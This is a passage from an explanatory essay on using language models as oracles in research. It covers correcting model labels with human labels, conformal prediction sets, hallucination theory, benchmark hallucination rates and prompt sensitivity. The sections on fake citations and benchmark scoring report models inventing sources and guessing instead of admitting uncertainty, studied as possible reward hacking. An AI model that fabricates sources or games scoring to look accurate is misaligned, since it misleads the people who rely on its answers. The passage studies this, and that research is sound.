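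| Model and people disagree on | Plain correction | Weighted correction | 200 labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of items | 4.3 | 4.1 | 6.9 |
| 20% of items | 6.2 | 5.5 | 6.9 |
| 30% of items | 7.6 | 6.4 | 6.9 |

Angelopoulos and colleagues require the model to be independent of the labelled data. If the council tried ten prompts on its 200 commenters and kept the one that matched them best, the measured error would be too small, and the council would need fresh labels to measure it accurately. Public labels carry a similar risk with a closed model, since outsiders cannot check whether its training data included them.

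### Labels drawn with known odds

Social scientists usually want to compare groups, and even a very accurate model can mislead them about the differences. Suppose half of the commenters rent their homes, half own them, and 50% of each group approve of the bus lane. GPT-4o reads all the owners' comments correctly but mistakes support for opposition in 20% of the renters' comments. It is right 90% of the time overall, yet it finds 50% approval among owners and 30% among renters. Collecting more comments would only make the council more confident in a gap that doesn't exist.

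Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, simulated a regression on labels that were 90% accurate. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time. Their remedy, design-based supervised learning, replaces each label with a corrected value:

corrected value = prediction + (*R*/π) × (*Y* − prediction)

Here *R* is 1 if a person labelled the item and 0 otherwise, and π is the probability that the researchers would pick that item for labelling. π must be known and above zero for every item. The prediction comes from a second, smaller model, which learns from the labels how to improve on the language model's answers. To avoid predicting items with a model that was trained on them, the researchers split the items into groups and predict each group with a model trained on the others.

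If the council uses GPT-4o's answers as the predictions, π is 0.02, so each labelled mistake counts 50 times. A labelled supporter whom GPT-4o mistook for an opponent gets a corrected value of 0 + 50 × 1 = 50, and a labelled opponent whom it mistook for a supporter gets 1 − 50 = −49. Everyone else keeps GPT-4o's 0 or 1. The corrected values make no sense as descriptions of individuals, but the total for everyone is 6,200 − 28 × 50 + 12 × 50 = 5,400, which is 54% of 10,000.

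The odds of a comment being labelled must be known, but they don't have to be equal. The council could label one long comment in ten and one short comment in a hundred, then weight the mistakes it finds by 10 and 100. In tests on 18 datasets, Egami and colleagues found low bias and confidence intervals that contained the true value about as often as they should. Their proof is for large samples, however, and in a small sample a few mistakes with a weight of 100 can change the estimate a lot.

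### Drawing conclusions without labels

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often conclusions are wrong when researchers skip the correction. They had 18 models, including GPT-4o, repeat 37 labelling tasks from published social science with several prompts each, producing 13 million labels. Then they tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They ran each test once with human labels and again with each set of model labels, and counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the human one.

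GPT-4o had the lowest error rate, 31%, while the smallest models were wrong about half the time. The 31% is the average of its error rates in two cases. When the human labels showed no significant difference, GPT-4o's labels showed one 26% of the time. When the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels showed no significant difference 32% of the time and a difference in the opposite direction 4% of the time. Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion about a real difference, the estimated size was off by 41% on average.

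Some of these errors are less serious than they sound, because changing only a few labels can move a result across the usual significance threshold of *p* = 0.05. Errors were most common near the threshold, but they remained substantial far from it. High accuracy did not prevent errors either, since on one task some labels scored 93% on a standard accuracy measure and still led to wrong conclusions half the time.

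Baumann and colleagues use "LLM hacking" for any wrong conclusion caused by the choice of model, prompt or settings, even if the researcher made that choice in good faith. A dishonest researcher choosing among the combinations in the study could easily have found a significant difference for 94% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed none. With only the seven best models, the figure was still 70%.

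Baumann and colleagues then tested 21 ways to use a limited number of human labels. Mixing the two kinds of label, by replacing the model's with human ones where available, left false positives at 30% to 38%. Using 100 human labels without a model lowered them to about 10%. One correction method, confidence-driven inference, reached the intended 5% with the same number of labels by having people label the items that the model was most likely to get wrong. But the corrections missed more real differences than the uncorrected mixture did, by up to 60 percentage points. With 1,000 labels, using only the human labels was the best method overall, with an error rate of about 20%.

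That last result is surprising, since the theory behind *PPI++* implies that a model's answers should never make an estimate worse once they have the right weight. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) also found that both prediction-powered inference and the design-based method beat expert labels alone, although the design-based method did badly on some datasets for reasons the researchers could not identify. Part of the explanation may be that the benchmark measured how far each estimate was from the one a full set of expert labels would give, whereas Baumann and colleagues counted how often a conclusion changed. The theory also applies to large samples, and 100 labels may be too few to estimate a good weight.

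The evidence that having some human labels helps is much more consistent than the evidence that adding a model to them helps. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026), which covered three psychology experiments, corrections based on human answers consistently improved on the model's raw estimates as the share of human answers grew.

### A set of answers instead of one

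The council can use a corrected average to estimate how many commenters approve, but not to determine whether a particular resident does. Conformal prediction comes closer to what the user of an oracle wants, because its guarantee applies to the next query. It returns a set of answers that contains an acceptable one with probability at least 1 − α, where α is an error rate the user chooses.

*Conformal Language Modeling* (2023) introduced a version that keeps drawing answers until a calibrated rule tells it to stop, but it needs the model's probability for each answer, which some services hide. Su, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *API Is Enough*, need only the text:

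1. Collect *n* questions with known right answers, and draw the same number of replies to each, for example 30.
2. Score every distinct reply. The score is lower, meaning more trustworthy, if the reply came up often, if the replies to that question varied little, and if the reply resembles the most common one in meaning.
3. Write down the score of the right answer to each question. If the model never drew the right answer, the score is infinite.
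4. Sort these *n* scores from lowest to highest. The threshold *q* is the score in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
5. For a new question, draw and score replies in the same way, and return all those that score *q* or lower.

With 99 labelled questions and α = 0.1, *q* is the 90th lowest score. If the new question comes from the same source as the others, the score of its right answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This guarantee depends only on the order of the scores, so it still holds with a bad scoring rule, though the sets become larger.

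Su and colleagues tested the method on trivia questions with Llama-2-13B, using only the model's text. When they allowed 20% errors, 80.1% of the sets contained the right answer, and the average set had 2.19 answers. With 30% errors allowed, the average fell to 1.08. On a harder collection of questions, the average was 5.33 even with 35% errors allowed.

Many algorithms need exactly one answer, although a person can look through five. If a sorting program requests the more urgent of two complaints and gets both back, the result doesn't rank them and only indicates that someone should be asked.

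For PROSE's ratings, the set would be a range. Suppose 99 people rated one randomly chosen statement each, and the 90th smallest of GPT-4o's errors was 1.4 levels. Then GPT-4o's score, plus or minus 1.4, would contain the true rating for at least 90% of new pairs of people and statements. But PROSE's theorem requires a limit that holds for every score the program uses, and in a run with 20,000 scores, about 2,000 could fall outside the range. To reduce the expected number to one, α would have to be 1/20,000, which would require at least 19,999 labels, almost as many as there are queries.

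More than 10% of the scores that decide which statement PROSE adds could be outside the range, because picking the statement that appears to score highest favours inflated scores.

Even without such selection, the promised 90% is an average over all queries. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) notes that the usual method applies one threshold to every prompt. The method could therefore succeed on 99% of easy questions and only 60% of hard ones and still meet the 90% guarantee. Su and colleagues checked for this by grouping questions by the size of their sets. One competing method was right 70.0% of the time overall but only 49.4% of the time in its worst group. At the same setting, Su and colleagues' method was right at least 76.7% of the time in every group.

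### When the model never draws the right answer

No threshold can select an answer that the model didn't produce. In Su and colleagues' method, if too many labelled questions have infinite scores, the threshold is also infinite. The theorem then holds only for the set of all possible answers, which isn't useful.

In *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (Azizi, 2026), Qwen3-8B produced the right answer at least once in 50 draws for 81% of trivia questions and 37% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts. The prediction sets included the right answer whenever it was among the draws, but still fell short of the 90% target. Across six datasets, a model four times as large raised the share of questions with a right answer among the draws only from 61% to 66%.

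In *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) calculate in advance which error rates can be guaranteed. They count the labelled questions for which none of the model's sampled answers is acceptable and divide by *n* + 1, where *n* is the number of labelled questions. If 50 out of 499 questions fail, the user can't expect an error rate below about 10%. In their tests with 20 sampled answers per question, the sets usually missed targets below the calculated limit and met those above it. Sampling more answers lowered the limit, but by less and less.

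A user also has to allow for the threshold discarding acceptable answers. *MiRD* (2026) calculates this risk separately from the risk that the model draws none. If the model draws no acceptable answer to 10% of questions, and the threshold discards all the acceptable ones for 5% of the rest, the total error rate is 14.5%.

The program can also add a warning that the right answer may be missing. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025), which treats the model as a "query oracle", describes a method that divides a limited number of draws among the questions and warns when the answer could be one it hasn't seen. Azizi tested such warnings on 29 combinations of models and datasets, and counted a question as a success if the set contained the right answer or if the warning was justified. His own detector succeeded on 92% of questions, but it issued a warning on 46% of them, and only 57% of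 the warnings were justified. A method based on *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* succeeded on 99% and issued a warning on 85%. An engineer who gets a warning on half of all queries still needs another way to answer those queries.

### Asking the model about its own answer

Labels can also be used to train a program to predict which answers are wrong. *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries* (Sam, Finzi and Kolter, 2025) sends the model about 50 yes-or-no questions after each answer, such as "Do you think your answer is correct?", and records the probability of "yes" for each. A linear formula, fitted to answers already marked right or wrong, combines these probabilities into a prediction.

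If a model tends to say "yes" to a certain question when it is wrong, the formula counts that "yes" against the answer. On grade-school mathematics problems, the confidence GPT-4o-mini stated in reply to a single question ranked a random right answer above a random wrong one only 55% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The combined formula did so 73% of the time. On programming problems, it scored 79%, compared with 56% for semantic entropy, which measures disagreement between repeated samples of the model's answer.

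If a service hides its probabilities, the user can estimate them by asking each follow-up question several times. This is expensive, because asking 50 follow-up questions even once for each of PROSE's 20,000 scores would add a million queries.

A ranking that is right 79% of the time is good enough to decide which answers a person should check first, but it guarantees nothing about the others. The marks for mathematics and programming also came from GPT-4o, so the formula was fitted to predict the marks GPT-4o gives to GPT-4o-mini's answers. Predicting human judgements would require fitting the formula to human labels.

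### When the queries or the model change

All these guarantees require the new queries to resemble the labelled ones. If the council corrects GPT-4o using comments about a bus lane and then applies the same 8-point correction to comments about a school closure, it has no guarantee. Egami and colleagues explicitly exclude such cases and recommend their method for collections that are complete before labelling starts. PROSE is a difficult case because it writes new statements in every run, so the statements labelled last month may not represent this month's.

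The guarantee also requires the model and its settings to stay the same. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, calibrated eight small open models on a multiple-choice exam and then changed only the temperature or the precision of the stored weights. With matching settings, the prediction sets contained the right answer 90% of the time. With different settings, this fell to 64% on average and 51% in the worst case. Most of the drop occurred at low temperatures, and a customer who sets the temperature knows about that change. Lower precision made the drop larger, and a provider can change the precision without telling anyone.

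Doula and Mühlhäuser's simplest remedy is to calibrate separately for every setting that might occur and use the largest threshold. This makes the sets larger, but it works for someone who runs an open model and can list the settings. A customer of OpenAI can't calibrate for a change that hasn't happened yet.

That customer can keep collecting labels instead. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a few new labels with many predictions to detect when a deployed model's error rate has become harmful. It builds on monitoring methods that limit the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period, however often the user checks. If another language model judges the outputs, an apparent decline may come from the judge rather than the deployed model, and *Who Drifted* (2026) develops a test to distinguish the two.

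Changing models takes less work here than it would for someone who has only an old error rate, because the labels describe the residents and not GPT-4o. When OpenAI withdraws GPT-4o in January, the council can run the same 10,000 comments through gpt-6-luna, compare the new answers with the 200 labels it already has from residents, and get a valid estimate without phoning anyone again.

### The price and quality of labels

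Labelling is expensive because precision grows slowly with the number of labels. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many labels, and a result for a small group needs labels from that group. If only 20 of the council's 200 commenters live in the neighbourhood with the bus lane, the margin of error for that neighbourhood is about 20 percentage points.

Conformal methods can work with fairly few labels. Li and colleagues got similar results on trivia questions when they calibrated on 10% of their 4,000 questions instead of half. *Unifying Conformal Language Tasks with In-Context Ensembles* (2026) used only 100 labels to choose which sentences of a text to keep, and average coverage stayed within one point of the target on all seven datasets. But a user has only one set of 100 labels, so the result depends partly on luck. With a target of 90%, the true success rate after calibration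 will usually be between 84% and 95%.

The sample also has to stay random after some people refuse to take part. If supporters of the bus lane are more willing to answer the phone, the correction will push the estimate towards their view.

Wrong labels are harder to notice, because the method assumes that the labels are correct. Baumann and colleagues removed every item on which their annotators disagreed, which few users can do. Boehmer and colleagues could not reach PROSE's reviewers. In that situation, a stranger who reads a review can only guess how far its writer would agree with a statement, much as GPT-4o does. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) addresses imperfect human labels in Egami and colleagues' method.

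*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) uses no human labels. It combines several imperfect measurements, such as the answers of different models, and works out their error rates from the pattern of agreement between them. To do this, it has to assume that the measurements err independently once the true answer is fixed. The researchers provide diagnostic checks for this assumption. A user would need them, because when Boehmer and colleagues tested two prompts on the Bowling Green votes, both were wrong about the same four people.

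## Can false answers be trained away?

If developers could train language models to stop giving false answers, there would be much less need to tolerate errors, draw many candidates or collect human labels. Some researchers think this is largely possible, because models guess partly as a result of how developers test and reward them. Others have proofs that every model must get something wrong, or argue that making things up is built into the way language models work.

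In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) attribute false answers in large part to how models are rewarded. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. When they asked GPT-4o for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, it invented a title and gave the wrong year.

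### How learning from true text leads to false answers

Developers first train a base model on a huge collection of text, so that the probabilities it assigns match how often different texts occur. Kalai and colleagues prove that a well-trained base model should produce some kinds of error even if every sentence in the collection is true. Their proof rests on the idea that generating only valid text is at least as hard as telling valid text from invalid text.

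Let V be the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible but false ones, with sizes |V| and |E|. Imagine a test in which half the items come from the training text and half are random members of E. Any base model can take this test if we count a text as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Let err_iiv be the share of items that this method gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and err the share of the model's own output that is false. Then

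err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. For a birthday there are 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so the term is 2/364, or about half a percentage point. The term δ measures poor calibration as the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the 1/|E| threshold and the share of the training text that does. Training tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its training score just by scaling those probabilities up or down.

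The method can make two kinds of mistake on the test, and both imply false output. If it accepts a tenth of the texts in E, each of those has a probability above 1/|E|, so together they make up more than a tenth of the model's output. If it rejects a tenth of the training text, about a tenth of a well-calibrated model's output must also fall below the threshold. Valid texts can account for little of that output, since there are few of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so nearly all of it is false. The factor of 2 appears because each kind of mistake affects only half of the test. If the method gets 10% of birthday items wrong and δ is 0, the model must give a false birthday at least 19% of the time.

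No pattern in the data predicts a birthday, so a model has to have seen it. To estimate how often a model will lack a fact, Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species that appear only once in the notes. Turing's method then puts the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species at about 20%. In the same way, the share of training examples that state a fact found nowhere else in the data indicates how often the model will face a fact it has never seen. If *sr* is this share, *N* is the number of training examples and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any one question, then with probability at least 99%

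err ≥ *sr* − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

With a billion examples, 364 wrong dates and *sr* at 20%, a perfectly calibrated base model gives a false birthday at least 19% of the time. With only a million examples, the third term grows to 12 percentage points and the lower bound drops to about 8%. For large *N*, the bound can't be much higher than *sr*, because Kalai and colleagues also describe a way to train a calibrated model whose error rate is hardly above *sr*.

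Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved an earlier version for models that generate text without a question and never reply "I don't know". Despite their title, they warn readers not to conclude that hallucination is inevitable, since further training can reduce it, though it makes the model less calibrated. They also point out that their lower bound on hallucination doesn't apply to arithmetic or to facts seen many times, such as the titles of most published papers.

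Models still make such mistakes, but for other reasons, which a better model may remove. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered that "DEEPSEEK" contains two or three Ds. One likely reason is that it receives the word in chunks ("D", "EEP", "SEE", "K") rather than letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons before it answers, spelled the word out and counted one D.

The floor also does not apply to claims about a document in the prompt. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason why a model must invent things about such a document, because one can check the output against it and discard whatever doesn't match. PROSE gives GPT-4o the review to judge, so a fact missing from the training data does not explain why the model invents a weight gain that the reviewer never mentioned.

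### Why models keep guessing

After the first stage, developers train the model further to be helpful and accurate, which is called post-training. Kalai and colleagues argue that post-training leaves many hallucinations in place because most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average by guessing and 0 by declining, so a model that always guesses outscores an equally capable one that admits when it is unsure. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded this way. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit for admitting uncertainty, but possibly less than for a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

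Kalai and colleagues propose that each question should state a confidence threshold *t* that a model must reach before it answers. A wrong answer loses *t*/(1−*t*) points, a right one earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. For a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (They print 2, but their formula gives 2 for a threshold of two thirds.) For the model that is 30% sure, the expected score from a guess is now 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points, so it should decline. At 80% confidence the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer.

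Kalai and colleagues want these penalties in the benchmarks that developers already compete on, because a few separate hallucination tests would not outweigh hundreds of points for lucky guesses elsewhere. Their arithmetic proves that guessing raises expected scores under ordinary grading, but not that such grading made today's models guess, which is a claim about how companies choose and train them.

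They are right that hallucination is not inevitable for every system. A program that held a list of questions with correct answers, used a calculator for sums, and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. Their lower bound allows this because such a program is badly calibrated. It replies "I don't know" far more often than people do in ordinary text, so δ is large.

### Proofs that every model must fail somewhere

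Several researchers, including Xu and co-authors in 2024, have argued from the theory of computation that no model can avoid hallucination altogether. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) gives a version of the proof. Suppose a program can list all the models of some kind, and number the models and all possible questions 0, 1, 2 and so on. Then define the correct answer to each question as something other than what the model with the same number replies. Every model on the list is wrong about at least one question, however large it is and however its developer trained it.

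The proof is sound, but it has little bearing on questions about birthdays or complaints. It constructs a set of correct answers for which every model on the list hallucinates, without giving any reason to think that the questions people ask have such answers. It also counts every reply that differs from the correct answer as a hallucination, even "I don't know". Under the usual definition, a hallucination is a false statement presented as fact, so a model that always replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate.

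Mohsin and colleagues also state that each model can be made to fail on infinitely many questions. Their printed proof guarantees only one failure per model, because it assigns to question *k* the model numbered *k* mod (*k*+1), which is always *k*. The statement is still true, since listing every model infinitely often repairs the proof.

Another of their theorems uses a real problem: determining whether a computer program will eventually stop or run forever. Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program. If a model made only finitely many mistakes, adding a table of the right answers for those cases would produce a perfect procedure, which is impossible. Any model must therefore make infinitely many mistakes on this problem.

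This holds only if the model has to answer yes or no every time. A cautious program could run the given program for one minute, answer "it stops" if it does, and otherwise answer "I don't know", and it would never be wrong. Mohsin and colleagues rightly object that a refusal reveals incompleteness, but an algorithm can handle a refusal much more easily than an undetected false answer. They also argue that a finite model can't store an unlimited number of arbitrary facts, but it can decline to answer about those it hasn't stored.

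### The argument that rewards are not the cause

*Incentives or Ontology?* (Ackermann and Emanuilov, 2025) rejects Kalai and colleagues' explanation. A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, continues a text with statistically likely text. Ackermann and Emanuilov argue that nothing inside it represents the absence of knowledge, so it can't detect when it lacks the facts, and that rewards can change only the style of what it writes.

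Their evidence is a program they call a Licensing Oracle, which checks a model's answer against a structured database and withholds it unless the database confirms it. On questions about American rivers and about philosophers, no false answer got through. But a filter that passes only what a correct database confirms would block false answers from any source. The experiment is therefore a good argument for using such a filter where a suitable database exists, but it has no bearing on what better training could achieve without one. Ackermann and Emanuilov also report that the model kept giving false answers after prompting and further training had encouraged it to abstain, but this doesn't show that every such attempt must fail.

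A transformer always has to produce some token, and it can produce the tokens for "I don't know". Ackermann and Emanuilov accept that a model can learn to write this in certain contexts, but they deny that the model contains anything that indicates when it should. Researchers can test that claim.

### An experiment with fake citations

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, ran such a test as part of a larger study. Reward hacking means scoring well on a stand-in for a goal while doing worse on the goal itself. Evaluators who like to see sources but don't check them might reward a model for inventing them. Naboulsi publicly registered his hypotheses and methods before querying any model.

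He wrote 900 questions, divided equally among US case law, medicine and other academic research. A third of them concern well-known works, a third concern real works that few others cite, and a third have no correct citation at all. He put them to three families of open-weight models with 8, 13 and 70 billion parameters, each at four stages from base model to finished release. Every model received each question in four forms:

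- the question alone
- the question with a request for at least two citations
- the question with a note that admitting uncertainty is better than giving a wrong citation
- the question with a request for an answer as long as the one with citations, but no mention of sources

The models gave 43,200 answers containing 40,840 citations. Software looked up each citation in scholarly and legal databases, and a language model with web search rechecked every one the databases did not confirm.

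Asking for citations cut the share of answers with at least one fake citation from 9% to 0.8% among base models, but raised it from 34% to 74% among post-trained models. Asking post-trained models for a long answer raised the share only to about 45%, so length explains only part of the increase. A more conservative version of the analysis put the gap between the two requests at 13 points instead of 28.

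The base models look more truthful here than they are, because they rarely cite anything. Only 5% of answers from the 13-billion-parameter base model contained a citation, compared with 76% from its post-trained version. When Naboulsi added three more models, the increase among post-trained models was almost the same, but the base version of Qwen2.5-72B also produced more fake citations when asked for sources (48% to 72%).

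His other main prediction failed. He reasoned that if models invent sources because they are rewarded for it, fake citations should increase most on questions where a real source exists but is hard to recall. On those questions, fake citations rose from 5% of answers at the base stage to 57% at the final stage, but the increase was no steeper than on questions about famous works.

The timing of the increase also doesn't fit well with a simple explanation based on rewards. Most of the increase came in the first stage of post-training, in which a model learns to imitate example answers and receives no reward. After that stage, the odds of a fake citation were ten times those of the base model, and they reached 17 times after training on people's preferences. Perhaps the examples taught the models that a good answer includes sources, but not how to tell whether they had any. Naboulsi himself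 points out that instruction-following could explain the main result, since a model told to supply two citations will do so whether or not it can recall two.

He did show that a careless evaluator would make things worse. He trained a small model to prefer post-trained answers, using only surface features of their citations, and it chose them over base answers 86% of the time. When both answers had equally many citations, the figure fell to 52%, so the model was rewarding the number of citations.

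Naboulsi trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of an 8-billion-parameter model as it wrote each citation. On new questions, the classifier ranked a random fake citation as more suspect than a random real one 89% of the time. A rough measure of question difficulty did so only 52% of the time. This counts against Ackermann and Emanuilov, because the model's activations distinguish many of its invented citations from real ones, and training could in principle teach the model to use that signal to say "I don't know". However, a classifier that had learned to separate true from false statements in general did no better than chance on the citations, so there may be no general signal for falsehood.

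The exact percentages are uncertain. Naboulsi checked a sample of 150 citations by hand and found that the automatic process caught 78% of the fake ones, and that about a fifth of those it called fake were real. He was the only person labelling them. The study included no closed models, so it gives no rate for GPT-4o.

### How often current models answer when they should decline

A widely used measure for closed models comes from Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis. It has 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The models get no search tools, and the prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident. Another language model then marks each reply as right, partly right, wrong or not attempted. Jackson and colleagues define

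hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

The rate leaves out the questions that the model answered correctly, so a rate of 86% does not mean that 86% of the model's answers are false. If a model is right on 50 of 100 questions, a rate of 86% means that it gave wrong answers to 43 of the other 50, and a rate of 4% means that it gave wrong answers to two.

In November 2025, only three of the 36 models tested gave more right answers than wrong ones, so a model that declined every question would have come fourth. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 set a record by getting 57% right, but The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* gave its hallucination rate as 86%, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. The 86% agrees with the model's net score of 20 on Artificial Analysis's page. The net score is right answers minus wrong ones per 100 questions,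 so a model with 57 right answers and a score of 20 gave 37 wrong ones, which is 86% of the 43 it didn't get right.

By late 2026 the lowest hallucination rates were far below that. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revised version from October, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon both have a rate of 4%. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67, and answers 79% of the questions correctly. Of the remaining 21%, about 12 percentage points are therefore wrong answers, a hallucination rate of roughly 57%.

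The table works out similar figures for several models, per 100 questions. The last column ignores partly right answers.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Right answers as a share of right and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (2025) | 16 | 22 | 26% | 42% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 39 | 49 | 81% | 44% |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 39 | 39 | 64% | 50% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus (2025) | 36 | 31 | 49% | 54% |
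| GPT-5.5 (2026) | 57 | 37 | 86% | 61% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (2026, revised test) | 79 | 12 | 57% | 87% |

The last column matters most when a model is used as an oracle, because a program acts on the answers it gets. Claude 4.5 Haiku has the lowest hallucination rate in the table, but its answers are the least likely to be right. GPT-5.5 has the highest rate, but it can answer so many questions correctly that its answers are right more often than those of any 2025 model listed. A low hallucination rate shows that a model usually declines when it can't answer correctly, and even a very small model can do that. LFM3-1.7B, with 1.7 billion parameters, has a rate of 8% on the revised test, close behind the two Gemini models.

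Google's models give the best evidence that developers can change this behaviour quickly. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports a 38-point drop between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, from 88% to 50%. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 4%. The October revision removed questions that had become too easy, so its results are not strictly comparable with earlier ones. But removing questions that most models got right should have little effect on a rate that excludes right answers, and it can't plausibly account for a fall from 50% to 4%.

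Google may have trained the model to decline, or added a separate component that withholds doubtful answers, which would be closer to what Ackermann and Emanuilov recommend. The scores don't show which method Google used, and outsiders can't tell because the model is closed. The method doesn't matter to someone using the model as an oracle, as long as the false answers stop.

Grading has begun to change in the direction Kalai and colleagues wanted. According to Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index*, version 5.0 of Artificial Analysis's main ranking gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on this benchmark and 5% to avoiding hallucination on it. If only accuracy counted, any guess with a chance of being right would raise a model's expected score. Under these weights, if a model is right on 50 of 100 questions and declines the rest, guessing on one more adds 0.1 points to its overall score if it is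 right and subtracts 0.1 if it is wrong, so guessing raises its expected score only if it is more than 50% sure. For a model that is right on 79 and declines the other 21, a wrong answer subtracts about 0.24 points, so it would need to be more than about 70% sure.

### Using an oracle that can decline

If a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and 43 incorrectly, and leaves 7 unanswered, 54% of its answers are right. If it still answers 50 correctly but only two incorrectly, 96% of its answers are right, but it leaves 48 questions unanswered. A classical oracle always answers, so an algorithm written for one has no instructions for unanswered questions, and the programmer has to add some.

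In the sorting example, if the model declines to judge whether complaint A is more urgent than complaint B, the program could ask a person. It could also look for a third complaint, C, that the model ranks below A and above B, which settles their order if both answers are right. Failing that, it could list A and B as tied and produce a partial order instead of a full one. At the rates above, the 8,977 comparisons needed to merge-sort 1,000 items would produce about 4,300 refusals and 180 wrong answers. Comparing complaints is probably easier than the benchmark's questions, so the real numbers might be much lower.

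Even a model that behaved ideally under Kalai and colleagues' scheme would not provide the guarantee that PROSE's theorem requires. A perfectly calibrated model that answers only when it is at least 90% sure can still get up to a tenth of its answers wrong, and any of those errors could be large.

PROSE currently gives GPT-4o no way to decline, since its discriminative query requires a number from 1 to 6. Naboulsi's results suggest that this matters. When he told the models in his prompt that admitting uncertainty was better than guessing, the share of answers with any citation fell from 68% to 32%. PROSE's scale avoids part of this problem. If a reviewer never mentioned the price of her pill, her review doesn't show whether she would call it too expensive, but GPT-4o can still follow PROSE's instruction to give a 1 to any statement unrelated to what she wrote. The score then measures how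 well the statement matches her text, which may differ from how much she would agree with it.

If PROSE's designers added "I don't know" as a seventh option, they would have to decide how to count it. Counting it as non-support would keep PROSE from matching a person with a statement based on a guess, but her whole group could then lose its statement. In the earlier example with 14 people, the theorem guaranteed GPT-4o's statement only the 12 supporters it needed, so a single "I don't know" among them could block it. People with the shortest or most unusual comments would probably get this answer most often, so their groups would be the most likely to lose their statements. Asking those people directly would avoid this, if PROSE's operators can reach them.

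Refusals do much less harm in generative queries. PROSE already chooses from a pool of candidates, so if GPT-4o declined to write a statement for a group with nothing in common, the program could choose from the others.

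## Does prompt sensitivity lie in the model or in the scoring?

A reliable oracle should give the same answer to two wordings of the same question. In tests of language models, accuracy seemed to depend on details as small as a colon, but later work traced much of that effect to how researchers had scored the replies. Better code can fix scoring errors, but it would not make the model itself less sensitive to wording.

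### Colons and capital letters

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the layout of prompts. For example, a format might introduce a text with "Passage:" or "PASSAGE", or label the options (A) and (B) or [A] and [B]. They measured the spread, the difference in accuracy between the best and worst formats, on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks.

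With ten random formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 percentage points and the largest was 76, for LLaMA-2-13B. For GPT-3.5, the median was 6.4 and the largest was 56. Formats that suited one model often didn't suit another. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least two points, there was about a 14% chance that switching to another format would put it at least two points behind.

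The 76-point difference is an extreme case, and these are old models. For most of these results, Sclar and colleagues counted an answer as right if the model gave the correct option a higher probability than any other, without checking what the model would have written.

### When the marking is too strict

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity comes from such scoring methods. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o-mini, on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates per benchmark. The templates worded the instructions and the request for an answer differently but kept the questions the same.

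Hua and colleagues first scored Google's Gemma-2 on a set of school science questions by comparing the probabilities of the answer options. Its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. They then had Gemini 2.0 Flash judge whether Gemma-2's written answers matched the correct answers in meaning, and the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points, around a mean of 90%. The ranking of the four open models also became much more stable, as the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

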